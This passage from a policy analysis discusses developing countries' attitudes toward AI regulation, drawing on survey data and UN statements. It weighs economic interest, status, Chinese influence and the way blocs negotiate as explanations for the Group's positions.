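Surveys suggest that people in developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones, though this does not mean they oppose rules. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. Across all the countries, 70 percent thought AI needs regulation.

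The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In India, 89 percent trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, which fits the Indian government's preference for national rules. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans and Germans. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a serious accident or the arrival of a popular new service.

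Neither survey measured whether people would accept limits on AI before their country had received any help. Someone who trusts a chatbot and wants regulation may have no view on whether a licensing treaty should include technology transfer. But the surveys do show that a government in the global South could support stricter rules without obviously defying its voters.

### Why governments take these positions

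Economic interest explains much of the pattern. Developing states are most willing to support limits whose costs would fall on foreign companies, and most critical of limits that raise their own costs or deny them technology. But economic interest does not predict individual positions very well. The United Arab Emirates has large AI ambitions and still signed the appeal for compulsory tests, while Nigeria, which builds no frontier models, warned against paranoia. Milei's objection to regulation seems to come from his general distrust of government. A definition of self-interest broad enough to cover all these positions would cover any position, so it would explain little.

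Developing states plausibly also want status and a voice. Mottley told the General Assembly that rules for AI should be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A government that cared only about money would not spend so much of its speaking time on who writes the rules. It may also want a voice for practical reasons, since those who write a standard usually make it easy for themselves to meet. Separating the desire for status from these practical motives would require seeing whether states accept a burdensome rule that they had a real part in writing, and no such rule exists yet.

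Chinese influence probably affects the wording on restrictions and the silence about frontier developers, since China shares the Group's positions and has companies to protect. China also seeks support on AI directly. Its ambassador addressed the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building days before the statement of 8 May (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). But developing countries were already demanding a code on technology transfer in the 1970s, long before China had much technology to sell. China also cannot dictate the Group's text. *Joint Statement on Unilateral Coercive Measures* (Fu, 2025) was made on behalf of only 28 states, while the Group has over 130 members. Far more Group members vote for General Assembly resolutions against such measures, so the gap reflects reluctance to join a Chinese-led statement as well as disagreement.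 That reluctance and disagreement may also help explain why the Group asked only for restrictions to be "examined".

The way blocs negotiate best explains what the Group leaves out. Pakistan has a qualified view on pacing, Argentina rejects regulation in advance, and Kenya wants compulsory tests. Regardless of China's position, a statement that all three can accept will be vague about frontier AI.

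The equity framing might also have an effect of its own. Officials who have spent years describing AI as something their countries lack may find it harder to see it as something to limit. But nobody has isolated framing as a cause. The governments that use the equity framing most are also poorer, own fewer AI companies and negotiate through the Group, and any of these differences could produce the same positions. The two resolutions of 2024 allow a rough comparison, because one dealt at length with safety and the other mostly with capacity. Many developing states sponsored both, which suggests that the framing made little difference to them. But neither resolution placed any burden on its sponsors. A better test would be to show officials the same burdensome rule, such as the training licence, and describe it to half of them as protection from dangerous AI and to the other half as a way to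 stop a few companies from pulling further ahead.
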